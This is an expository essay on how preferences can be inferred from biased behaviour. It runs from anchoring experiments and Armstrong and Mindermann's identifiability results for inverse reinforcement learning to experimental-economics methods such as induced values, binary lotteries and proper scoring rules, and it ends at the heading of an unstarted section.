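# Inferring preferences from biased behaviour by assuming known goals

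## Why behaviour alone does not show what an agent wants

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what a person or machine wants by watching what it does. Economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases, psychologists when they study judgement and choice, and computer scientists when they build systems that learn a task from a human demonstrator. The task is difficult because people do not always do what serves them best. They forget, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, often in ways that recur from one person to the next. Their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Most methods for separating the two fix one of them in advance. For instance, an experimenter can pay people for reaching a goal, then attribute any consistent shortfall to how they pursued it.

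### The anchoring experiment

A classroom experiment shows why some such step is needed. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students at the Sloan School six products (two computer accessories, two wines, a book and a box of Belgian chocolates). Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then stated the most she would pay. The purchases were real. A random device chose which of the two answers would count, and the procedure gave students a reason to state their true maximum.

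The digits carry no information about wine or keyboards, yet students with higher numbers offered more. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers stated values between 57 and 107 percent higher than the others did. But the students' rankings hardly varied, and more than 95 percent of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the lesser one.

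A second experiment by Ariely and colleagues found a similar effect among people who knew exactly what they were pricing. This makes it harder to explain the first result by saying that few people know what a trackball is worth. The researchers played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT, then asked some whether they would hear it again if paid 10 cents and others whether they would if paid 50 cents. Everyone then stated the payment they would require for tones of several lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

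Researchers still dispute how large such effects generally are. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, using the same manipulation, reports very weak effects for common market goods and none for two-outcome lotteries. So $16 and $56 are not a reliable measure of how far a random number usually moves a price. But if a random number moves a price at all, we still need a reason to call the movement a bias and not a taste.

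The bids do not rule out the possibility that some people enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and will pay for the pleasure. Almost nobody believes this, but their disbelief does not come from the bids. A blog post, *Three anchorings*, compares anchoring with two other cases in which a single detail changes what people will pay for chocolate. In one the seller is rude, and in the other the chocolate tastes disgusting. These two effects are predictions, not experimental results, but they are easy to accept. The behaviour has the same form in all three cases, yet most people would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the flavour a preference, and would disagree about the rude seller.

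Economists have traditionally avoided this argument by assuming that a person's choices serve her preferences, which lets them infer the preferences from the choices. Paul Samuelson set out this approach, known as *revealed preference*, in the 1940s. Applied without exception, it would treat the influence of social security numbers on the Sloan students' choices as part of the students' preferences. Ariely and colleagues warn that checking for consistency may not expose the error, because a shopper who remembers her earlier choices and keeps her later ones in line with them can satisfy the axioms of revealed preference even if the first choice was arbitrary. They also cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still produce downward-sloping demand curves.

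### Planners and reward functions

A *preference* is what an agent wants, which can be written as a ranking of outcomes or as a utility function. A *bias* is a systematic rather than random departure from the choice that would best serve the agent's goal. The word is also used more loosely. *What are biases anyway* (2021) points out that biases include quite different kinds of things, among them changes in the preferences themselves, so a given formal model may be unable to express some of them.

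The formal treatment comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent with three objects:

- A *reward function* R gives a number, between −1 and 1, for how good each action is in each state of the world.
- A *policy* π specifies which action the agent takes in each state. It is a complete description of behaviour, including behaviour in situations that never come up.
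- A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. All of the agent's skill, limits and biases belong to the planner.

An observer who knows π wants to recover the pair (p, R). The first theorem is that π does not restrict R at all, because for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner is the one that turns every reward function into π. In the classroom, the bids fit a student who loves keyboards, a student who hates them and a student who cares only about the weather, as long as we can freely choose how each student turns desires into bids.

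This result matters in practice when a machine must act on someone's behalf with only her behaviour as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. The loss is how far the machine falls short of the best it could have done. For a reward function R and its negative, −R, the two losses add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results under R, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Her behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so an observer cannot rule out the one with the larger loss.

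Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless, because the ranking of outcomes and the best action stay the same. A more troublesome ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, for known environment dynamics and a known rate at which the agent discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each state. The agent behaves the same if each action's reward is increased by the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting point. Economists who estimate models of repeated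 choice face the same limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice probabilities determine only the differences between the values of actions, not the values themselves.

Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove these milder ambiguities, but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their observer does not know how far the agent is from optimal, so a suitable choice of p can also explain the agent's behaviour in each new environment.

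### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat. Scientists meet unlimited hypotheses all the time, and they usually cope by preferring the simpler ones. Would a preference for simple explanations do the same work here? Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not, and they start from three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

- The *indifferent planner* with zero reward. The agent wants nothing and carries out π regardless.
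- The *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for everything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The negation of the greedy pair. The agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function makes whatever it does the worst option. It wants to do anything else, and fails every time.

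Under the three degenerate pairs, a student who writes $56 for a keyboard has no desires, wants only to write $56, or wants to write any other number. None of these is a serious account of her, but all of them can be described briefly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any pair (p, R) fitting the behaviour, including the true one, needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The complexity of each degenerate pair therefore exceeds that of any other fitting pair, including the simplest, by at most some constant c.

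The second result is that if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R). Given any reward function, the planner −p does what p would do given the negative of that function. The two minus signs therefore cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the length of the program changes by at most c.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which such a reversal is easy to imagine. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The call fits both reward functions, although one is the exact negative of the other.

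It is proved without conditions that every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the behaviour, and that the degenerate pairs fit it. The claims about simplicity are also proved, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the few operations involved in short programs. The condition is needed because somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every rival is enormously long. What makes a language reasonable is an old open problem, though a language designed around the true pair would be a poor choice for finding it. Simplicity still fails to single out the true pair when running time is counted as well as program length, although for the two greedy pairs Armstrong and Mindermann need the extra assumption that a planner can read the program that computes the reward.

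"Comparable complexity" also allows large differences in probability. On the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. The propositions limit the size of the gap but don't determine which pair is shorter, and changing the programming language can reverse the order. An observer who relied on those ten bits would be basing conclusions about what people want on the choice of language.

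The sensible pair, the one people would endorse, could still be the shortest, with the degenerate pairs a few bits longer. Nothing proved so far rules this out, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it unlikely. A sensible pair contains much numerical detail about bias, such as how strong anchoring is, for whom, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also reflects judgements that vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, centuries of effort have produced no simple recipe for getting from behaviour to goals.

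These arguments give reason to think that the sensible pair is complicated. They give less reason to think that it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, as the conjecture requires. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might conceivably use something like human goals and failings. The best of the three arguments is that the sensible pair contains detail about bias and the degenerate pairs do not, but this supports the conjecture only if no short calculation can extract that detail from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation or shown that none exists. The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture.

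### Bidding for chocolate

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid one's true value. She values one kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions the number 60 or 0, and describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". Her bids are as follows.

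| Number mentioned | Milk, "sweet" | Dark, "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

Six accounts of her preferences and biases fit the table above. The most obvious is that she prefers milk chocolate and that anchoring shifts her bids by €10 in either direction. She may instead prefer dark chocolate and also have a "connotation bias", so that the word "sweet" raises her bid by €10 and the word "sour" lowers it by €10, whatever she thinks of the chocolate. In that case, she values milk at €30, adds €10 for the pleasant word and €10 for the high anchor, and bids €50. She values dark at €40, subtracts €10 for the unpleasant word, adds €10 for the anchor, and bids €40. The other accounts treat one or both biases as tastes. She may enjoy naming prices near a number she has just heard, or enjoy chocolate more when somebody calls it sweet.

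| What she values | Her biases |
|---|---|
| Milk over dark; naming prices near a recent number | None |
| Milk over dark | Anchoring |
| Dark over milk; naming prices near a recent number | Connotation |
| Dark over milk | Anchoring and connotation |
| Dark over milk; pleasant descriptions; naming prices near a recent number | None |
| Dark over milk; pleasant descriptions | Anchoring |

Anyone who knows which account is true can compute the bids, but the bids alone don't determine which of the six accounts is true. In this sense, preferences and biases together carry more information than behaviour does. Choosing among the six accounts takes another log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits, which must come from something other than the bids. This information matters to anyone buying this person a present. On the first two accounts the best present is milk chocolate, on the next two it is dark chocolate,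 and on the last two it is dark chocolate that the giver describes as sweet.

A thousand more such auctions would not help, because all six accounts predict the same bid in each. Letting her choose which number the auctioneer mentions seems more promising. If she has no biases and likes naming numbers close to the one mentioned, she should ask for 0, so that she can satisfy that taste at a low price. If anchoring is a bias that she knows about, she should ask for the price she would have bid anyway, which cancels the effect; if she does not know about it, she may choose at random. But if she asks for her own price, the account without biases fails only as it stands. An observer can still repair it by adding another taste, for naming numbers close to one's own valuation when asked.

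The repair looks contrived, and Armstrong agrees. He answers that it looks contrived to people because they already assume that others want money, consider one euro as good as another, and either know how to avoid an anchor or think it irrelevant. An observer with none of those assumptions has no reason to find the extra taste stranger than the bias. This seems right for such an observer. New experiments do rule out particular pairs, which is very useful to someone who starts with a few sound assumptions about people, but for someone who starts with none, each experiment only leads to another repair. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer has the whole policy from the start, so it can already predict the outcome of every behavioural experiment, but it still does not know the goal.

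*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms and partly qualifies this for a narrower problem, in which a user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. In the simplest case, the user has a fixed bias and misreads successes and failures with constant probabilities. If two options succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, and she mistakes half of all failures for successes, she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two users she is, however long the record.

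Biechy and colleagues also prove that intervention can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer secretly makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, but a user with confirmation bias who was confident enough at the outset explains the failures away and carries on. The same test can fail for a fixed bias, and whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias is an open question. The intervention works because the researchers consider only two kinds of user and specify how each of them learns. If they allowed any planner, a user who carried on after twenty failures might do so simply because she likes the option.

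### Normative assumptions

People distinguish one another's mistakes from their tastes, and often agree on which is which. If behaviour alone cannot show the difference, they must also be relying on assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*: beliefs, which cannot be learned from observing behaviour, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. They compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is do not imply statements about what ought to be.

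A normative assumption may be about an agent's internal structure. *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019) models a person in whom flavour affects an assessment through a designated internal component, while an anchor affects it without passing through that component. If only effects that pass through the component count as preferences, the response to flavour is a preference and anchoring is a bias, as most people would say. The post also describes a clearly non-human agent that behaves the same way but has different internal connections. Under the same rule, its anchoring is a preference and its response to flavour is a bias. An observer who wants to apply such a rule to people has to know which part of the brain corresponds to the component, and he cannot learn this from behaviour either.

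Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning most often assume that the planner is *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely and errors are random. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β equal to 1, an agent picks an option worth one unit more than its only alternative about 73 percent of the time, and one worth three units more about 95 percent of the time. An observer can invert this formula to infer values from how often the agent chooses each action. But if errors are not random, the inferred values can be wrong. If a bias leads someone to take the worse of two options nine times in ten, an observer who assumes β is 1 will conclude that she values it more, by about 2.2 units.

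How much an observer can infer about an agent's preferences depends on how much he assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about an agent that is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, he can in general recover only its favourite action in each state, not how it ranks the others. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function, given how often the agent visited each state. According to the paper, this stronger assumption is also less believable, because a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know the exact value of every action, and people do not.

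Researchers have three main ways to supply the information that behaviour leaves out. One is to study people whose goal is known. Experimental economists pay participants for an otherwise worthless object or action, so they know what it is worth to the participants. Some settings outside the laboratory come close. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a server in a game as earning 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which makes it easier to work out what the server believes. With enough known goals, researchers might also learn the planner, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) traces through earlier work.

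Another is to ask people, and to treat as their true preferences the judgements they reach once they are informed and have thought the matter over. *What are biases anyway* quotes a definition of this kind from the literature on libertarian paternalism, under which people prefer whatever they would choose if they knew all the facts, could reason without limit and had perfect willpower.

The third is to assume a rule of choice and infer the goal from it. In revealed preference the rule is perfect rationality, and in Boltzmann models it is rationality with random error. Psychologists who study how people understand one another use a closely related method, inverse planning, in which they ask what goals or beliefs would make a person's actions sensible.

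## Setting the goal with payments

An experimenter who wants to know a participant's goal can set one by paying her to achieve it. The participant trades tokens that are worthless in themselves but that the experimenter promises to exchange for cash at stated rates. Economists call the value that a token gains this way an *induced value*. Vernon Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976).

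In the anchoring experiment, nobody knew what a cordless keyboard was worth to any particular student, so nobody could say whether $16 or $56 was the mistaken bid. Induced value removes this main obstacle. Suppose the students had bid instead for a token that the experimenter would buy back for $30. A student who paid $56 for it would lose $26. Her bid could still reflect a preference for naming high numbers, but only if naming one were worth at least $26 to her.

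Smith thought that trading in tokens could teach us much about preferences, even though it may look artificial. In a laboratory, he wrote, "real people earn real money for making real decisions about abstract claims", and he considered those claims as real as a share of General Motors. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, adds that bonds, options and paper money also get their value from the rights attached to them. Nobody would buy Chrysler stock if it carried no claim to the company's earnings or assets.

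### A market with known demand

The experimenter gives each buyer a redemption schedule, a list of what he will pay her for each token she acquires. In a small market, Buyer 1 might receive $10 for her first token, $7 for her second and $4 for her third, and Buyer 2 might receive $9, $6 and $3. Each buyer keeps the difference between a token's redemption value and the price she paid for it. If tokens cost $5.50, Buyer 1 gains $4.50 on the first and $1.50 on the second, but would lose $1.50 on the third, so she earns the most by buying two.

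The same calculation at other prices gives her whole demand curve. Sellers receive cost schedules in the same way. Here one seller must pay the experimenter $2, $4 and $8 for successive tokens, and the other $3, $5 and $9.

| Price | Buyer 1 buys | Buyer 2 buys | Total demand | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| $7.50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $6.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $5.50 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
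| $3.50 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| $2.50 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

In Smith's general derivation, a buyer receives R(q) in total for q tokens, pays a price p for each, and has utility U for money. She chooses q to maximise U[R(q) − pq]. At the maximum, [R′(q) − p] · U′ = 0, and since U′ is positive, R′(q) = p. She buys until the next token would bring in no more than it costs. This condition doesn't depend on U, so the experimenter knows her demand without knowing how much she cares about money.

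He also knows the most the whole group could earn. In the market above, the four most valuable redemptions total $32 and the four cheapest tokens cost $14, so the traders can earn at most $18 in total. If the last worthwhile trade, between a $6 buyer and a $5 seller, doesn't happen, they earn $17, and the market's efficiency is 17/18, or 94 percent. Cox and Sadiraj report in *Incentives*, a survey of payment methods in economics experiments, that efficiency approaches 100 percent within a few repetitions of the double auction, in which buyers and sellers can all call out prices and accept one another's offers.

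A known market-clearing price also lets researchers detect mistaken expectations. Kenneth Arrow had proved, for a simple model of price adjustment, that when demand rises steadily, the actual price stays below the price that would clear the market. Smith tested this in two double auctions, one with 27 Stanford undergraduates and the other with 47 schoolteachers. He raised demand each trading period by giving the buyers new cards with higher redemption values. The traders knew only their own cards and the prices they heard. Arrow's prediction roughly held for three periods, with only one of fifteen contracts in the student market above the clearing price. Then the traders came to expect increases. Sellers asked for more, buyers agreed, and in the fifth period only one student contract was below the clearing price of $3.00. The schoolteachers' prices also overshot, one period later. If the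 traders had been buying and selling wine, a researcher might have attributed the high prices to a growing taste for it. Because Smith had set every buyer's value himself, he could look for the cause in the traders' expectations.

### What the payments have to do

Induced value works only if the participant treats the payments as her goal. Smith stated conditions for this in 1980 and in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, list the 1982 version as five precepts. Nonsatiation, saliency, dominance and privacy concern the participant's goal, and parallelism concerns whether laboratory results apply elsewhere.

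*Nonsatiation* means that the participant always prefers more money, so if two options are equally easy to choose and differ only in pay, she takes the one that pays more. This assumption is weak, because it doesn't require a second $10 to please her as much as the first. It still identifies her best action, since whatever earns the most money also gives the most utility under any utility function that rises with money. It also determines how she should trade one good for another. In Smith's example, a participant's pay depends on how many units she keeps for herself and on how much of a shared good her group agrees to provide, so the rate at which she should give up one for the other depends only on the payment schedule.

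Nonsatiation is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. No trading record can rule out that a trader who makes $6 wants to lose money and is very bad at it. The experimenter rules this out by assuming that people like money, which is about as safe as any assumption about what people want.

*Saliency* means that pay depends on what the participant does, in a way she understands. A fee for turning up is not salient, because she receives it whatever she does. Saliency is harder to achieve when she makes many decisions. If the experimenter pays for all of them, she may take a risk in one decision to balance a risk in another, so neither choice shows what she would have done if it were the only one. Cox and Sadiraj complain that economists often use payment rules with this kind of defect. A participant may also misunderstand how her choices affect her pay. Higher pay may induce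 a lazy participant to read the instructions properly, but it does little for one who has misread them and is sure she understood them. This can happen even when people sell an object whose cash value they know.

*Dominance* means that the payments outweigh whatever else the participant cares about in the task, such as the effort of thinking or the tedium of haggling. Smith writes the participant's utility as U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of getting it. In the small market above, Buyer 2 gains only 50 cents by buying a second token at $5.50. If she would give up 60 cents to avoid another round of haggling, she is right to stop at one token, but the experimenter will record a lost trade and an efficiency of 94 percent. Experimenters often pay a small commission on each trade to offset this effort, and Smith paid his own traders five cents. He concedes that the problem never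 quite goes away, because the experimenter sets the gross value of an action but cannot observe the effort to be subtracted from it. He calls this a "principle of indeterminacy", but thinks simple design measures deal with it in many laboratory experiments.

How much to pay is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Cox and Sadiraj cite a review of 74 studies by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, in which incentives improved average performance in 22 studies, made no difference in 28 and worsened it in 9. The size of the stakes can also change the result greatly. In a centipede game, players take turns either to end the game and claim the larger share of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow. If everyone is selfish, and knows that everyone else is, the first player should end the game at once. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran a three-player version in which the largest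 possible prize was $25.60 for some groups and $2,560 for others. Of the games that a player ended, 2.6 percent stopped at the first move with low stakes, compared with 72 percent in the last fifteen rounds with high stakes. The high-stakes result suggests that many people can reason backwards from the end of a game, although someone who had seen only the low-stakes games might have concluded that they cannot. It does not show whether the extra money made players think harder or made them less willing to risk relying on others to pass.

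*Privacy* means that each participant knows only her own payoffs. If she doesn't know what others earn, she cannot easily act on envy, generosity or a wish to come first. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel tested whether this matters in the early 1960s, with pairs of participants acting as competing firms. Players who did not know each other's profits behaved much as the standard theory of self-interested firms predicts. Results varied more when players did know, and some seemed to be maximising the joint profit or their lead over the other player. Fouraker and Siegel then paid for those goals directly. Pairs cooperated when they were offered a bonus for a combined profit above a certain level, and competed fiercely when the bonus went to whichever player earned more. This is some of the best evidence for induced value, because behaviour changed as theory predicted when the experimenters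 changed the goal they paid for.

Experimenters cannot always keep each participant's payoffs private from the others. Many theories of games assume that players know one another's payoffs, so testing those theories means revealing the payoffs. Participants may also arrive with motives that no payment scheme removes.

Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that each test of a theory also relies on auxiliary hypotheses, for example that the pay was adequate and the instructions were clear. When participants fall short of the best they could do, the cause may be the way they decide, or one of these hypotheses may be false. Unlike someone observing ordinary shopping, an experimenter can test most of these hypotheses. He can double the pay, rewrite the instructions or hide the other players' earnings, then see whether the shortfall remains.

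### Removing the attitude to risk

Nonsatiation is enough to detect mistakes only when the participant knows what each action will pay. Suppose two people are offered either $50 for certain or a coin flip for $110. One takes the $50 and the other takes the flip. Both may be choosing according to their preferences, because the value of each additional dollar may fall faster for the first person than for the second. To detect mistakes in such choices, an experimenter has to know the curvature of each person's utility function as well as its direction.

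Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced an ingenious solution to economics in 1979 (a statistician, C. A. Smith, had proposed it in 1961). They paid participants in lottery tickets. A player who ends with n tickets out of 100 has an n percent chance of a fixed prize and otherwise gets nothing. The prize and nothing are the only two results that can occur, so the curvature between them has no effect. If u is her utility for money, her expected utility is

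(n/100) · u(prize) + (1 − n/100) · u(0) = u(0) + (n/100) · [u(prize) − u(0)].

This is linear in n. Suppose she faces a gamble with a half chance of 72 tickets and a half chance of 16. Her overall chance of the prize is half of 72 percent plus half of 16 percent, or 44 percent, the same as if she held 44 tickets. She should therefore prefer this gamble to 40 tickets for certain, however cautious she is about money. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing, and who judges a gamble over tickets by the overall chance of winning the prize, should maximise the average number of tickets.

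Roth and Malouf needed this for a study of bargaining. John Nash's theory predicts how two people will divide something, based on the utility each would get from every possible agreement, and researchers had no way of knowing those utilities. With tickets they could set each player's utility for the prize at 1 and for nothing at 0, so that her utility for an agreement was her share of the tickets. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. Players who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected winnings in money, with more tickets going to the player whose prize was smaller. If one player can win $20 and the other $5, fully equal expected winnings would mean 20 tickets for the first and 80 for the second, so that each expects $4. Nash's theory cannot account for the difference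 between the two groups, because knowing the other player's prize does not change either player's utilities. Without the tickets, a defender of the theory could have replied that the researchers had misjudged those utilities. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that knowing both prizes changed what each player expected the other to accept.

That argument depends on the tickets making people risk neutral, meaning that they maximise the average payoff, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether they do. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) asked people to choose between lotteries and to put values on them, paying one group in tickets and the other in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The gap widened when participants had easy access to the average payoff of each option, even though those averages were all that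 a participant paid in tickets should have needed. Most experimenters stopped using the procedure.

In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) tested the method again using simple choices between lotteries. Several earlier tests had used auctions, where a bid depends on the bidder's expectations about her rivals as well as her attitude to risk. Participants were generally risk averse when playing for money, and paying them in tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when participants made several choices and the experimenters paid for one of them.

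A shift towards risk neutrality is less than the theory promises, and another group did not find even that at first. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitude, with each token worth a 1 percent chance of €5. In one test, participants chose among these four coin-flip lotteries:

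| Tokens on heads | Tokens on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 |

Everybody should have chosen the 72 and 16. Only 34 percent did, and most of the others chose one of the two safer lotteries. In the second test, 17 percent made the choices that maximise the average, and 11 of 110 people did so in both tests. Oechssler and Sofianos compared the results of the second test with those of 947 people who had taken it for money in the same laboratory, and the two distributions were not significantly different. In the published version of the paper, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) also fitted a structural model to the choices and found modest evidence of a slight move towards risk neutrality.

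Small stakes may explain some of this. Choosing the certain 38 tokens over the best lottery cost six tokens, or 30 cents on average, and a coin toss decided whether that test counted, which halved the expected loss to 15 cents. Participants might well not have bothered with the arithmetic for that amount. But the comparison with people paid in money suggests a simpler explanation, which is that many participants treated tokens like euros and were as cautious with them as they usually are with money.

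A more basic problem is that the procedure makes the goal known only if the participant combines the chances correctly, and whether she does is part of what the experimenter wants to measure. If she prefers 38 certain tokens, she may be misjudging her chance of the prize or she may dislike having two stages of luck, and the experimenter can't tell which from the tickets alone. Induced values are more reliable in designs like Smith's markets, where a trader knows for certain what each trade will pay. Where risk is unavoidable, an experimenter can pay the average result of many draws instead of the result of one. Oechssler and Sofianos cite a study by Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh in which most participants paid this way behaved as if risk neutral.

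### Paying for an honest belief

Payments can also give people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a participant glimpses an urn of red and white balls and thinks the next ball drawn has a 70 percent chance of being red. If an experimenter just asks her for the probability, she may answer carelessly. If he pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to the colour that comes up, she expects to earn the most by saying 100 percent for red. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

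The best-known example is the quadratic rule. It pays twice the probability she gave to the colour that comes up, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she reported. If she reports a probability r for red, her score is 1 − 2(1 − r)² when the ball is red and 1 − 2r² when it is white. If she believes the chance of red is p, her expected score works out as

1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(r − p)².

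Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when r = p. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, used a version in which the participant receives $25 plus $25 times the score, so that nobody can lose money. At those rates, someone who believes that red has a 70 percent chance faces these payments:

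| Reported chance of red | Pay if red | Pay if white | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $37.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 60% | $42.00 | $32.00 | $39.00 |
| 70% | $45.50 | $25.50 | $39.50 |
| 90% | $49.50 | $9.50 | $37.50 |
| 100% | $50.00 | $0.00 | $35.00 |

An honest report pays the most on average, but reporting 60 percent instead costs her only 50 cents on average, so the rule does little to discourage small inaccuracies. The table also shows that a report of 50 percent guarantees $37.50. A risk-averse participant may give up some expected pay to move towards that guarantee. Her report will then understate her confidence, and an experimenter who assumes it is honest will mistake her dislike of risk for a lack of confidence.

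One remedy is to pay the score in lottery tickets. Harrison and colleagues report that tickets did change people's reports in an earlier experiment of theirs, which used a two-outcome event like this one. In their 2014 experiment, they asked for more detailed reports. They briefly showed 126 students a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and had them spread 100 tokens over ten intervals for the percentage of red. In theory, ordinary levels of risk aversion make almost no difference to reports of this kind, so payment in money and payment in tickets should give the same answers. The answers agreed to within about two percentage points, and the average report was close to the truth. This supports the scoring rule but provides little evidence about the effect of tickets, because the same result would be expected if participants had treated tickets exactly like money.

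Reports were less accurate in one session, where the cage contained 11 percent red balls but students paid in money reported 25 percent on average. Harrison and colleagues attributed the gap to three students who they believed had not understood the task, including one who put every token above 80 percent and may have confused red with white. Without the three, the average fell to 16 percent. Their explanation is reasonable, but they reached it by assuming that nobody could sincerely have seen so much red. They knew from the payment rule what an honest answer would earn, but they still had to judge whether each student had understood the question.

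### Rapid pointing

Payments are most informative when the researcher can calculate the best action exactly. In 2003 Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy did this for a movement that takes less than a second. Participants had to touch a computer screen within a short time limit. Touching a green circle earned points, and touching a red circle that partly overlapped it could lose points. The researchers varied the size of the penalty and the position of the red circle.

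A participant's touches at that speed scatter around the point she aims for, so if she aims at the centre of the green circle, some will land in the red. If she aims further from the red, she avoids the penalty more often but sometimes misses the green circle. The researchers measured each participant's scatter and calculated which aim would earn her the most. Her efficiency is her average score divided by the score expected from that aim.

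In a simplified version, the target is a vertical strip 18 millimetres wide. Touching it earns 100 points, touching anywhere to its left loses 500, and touches scatter sideways around the aim with a standard deviation of 4.5 millimetres. Aiming at the middle hits the target about 95 percent of the time and the penalty area about 2 percent of the time, for an average of 84 points. The best aim is 2 millimetres right of the middle, which averages 90 points. If the penalty falls to 100 points, the best aim is only 0.8 millimetres right of the middle.

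Trommershäuser and her colleagues found that participants moved their aim away from the red circle when the penalty rose or the circle came closer, and that their scores came close to the maximum. In many other experiments, by contrast, people handle written probabilities badly. The shifts in aim are better evidence than the high scores that participants took the penalties into account. In the simplified version, someone who ignores the penalty and always aims for the middle still scores 94 percent of the maximum, but they would have no reason to shift their aim.

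Once researchers know the goal, they claim to measure how much a participant loses through her own decisions. In the example, a perfectly steady hand would score 100 points. Scatter reduces the best possible average to 90, and a poor choice of aim lowers her average to 84. If the participant wants only points, her decision caused the loss of the last 6, and no unusual preference can explain it. The researcher can then change the penalties and see how the loss changes, which shows how the same person acts on different goals. But he has to decide which of her limits to take as given. Trommershäuser and her colleagues treated the scatter of the hand as a fact about the body and the aim as a choice. It is much harder to separate a limit from a choice when a trader stops early because haggling is tiresome.

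## Taking people's considered judgements as their true preferences

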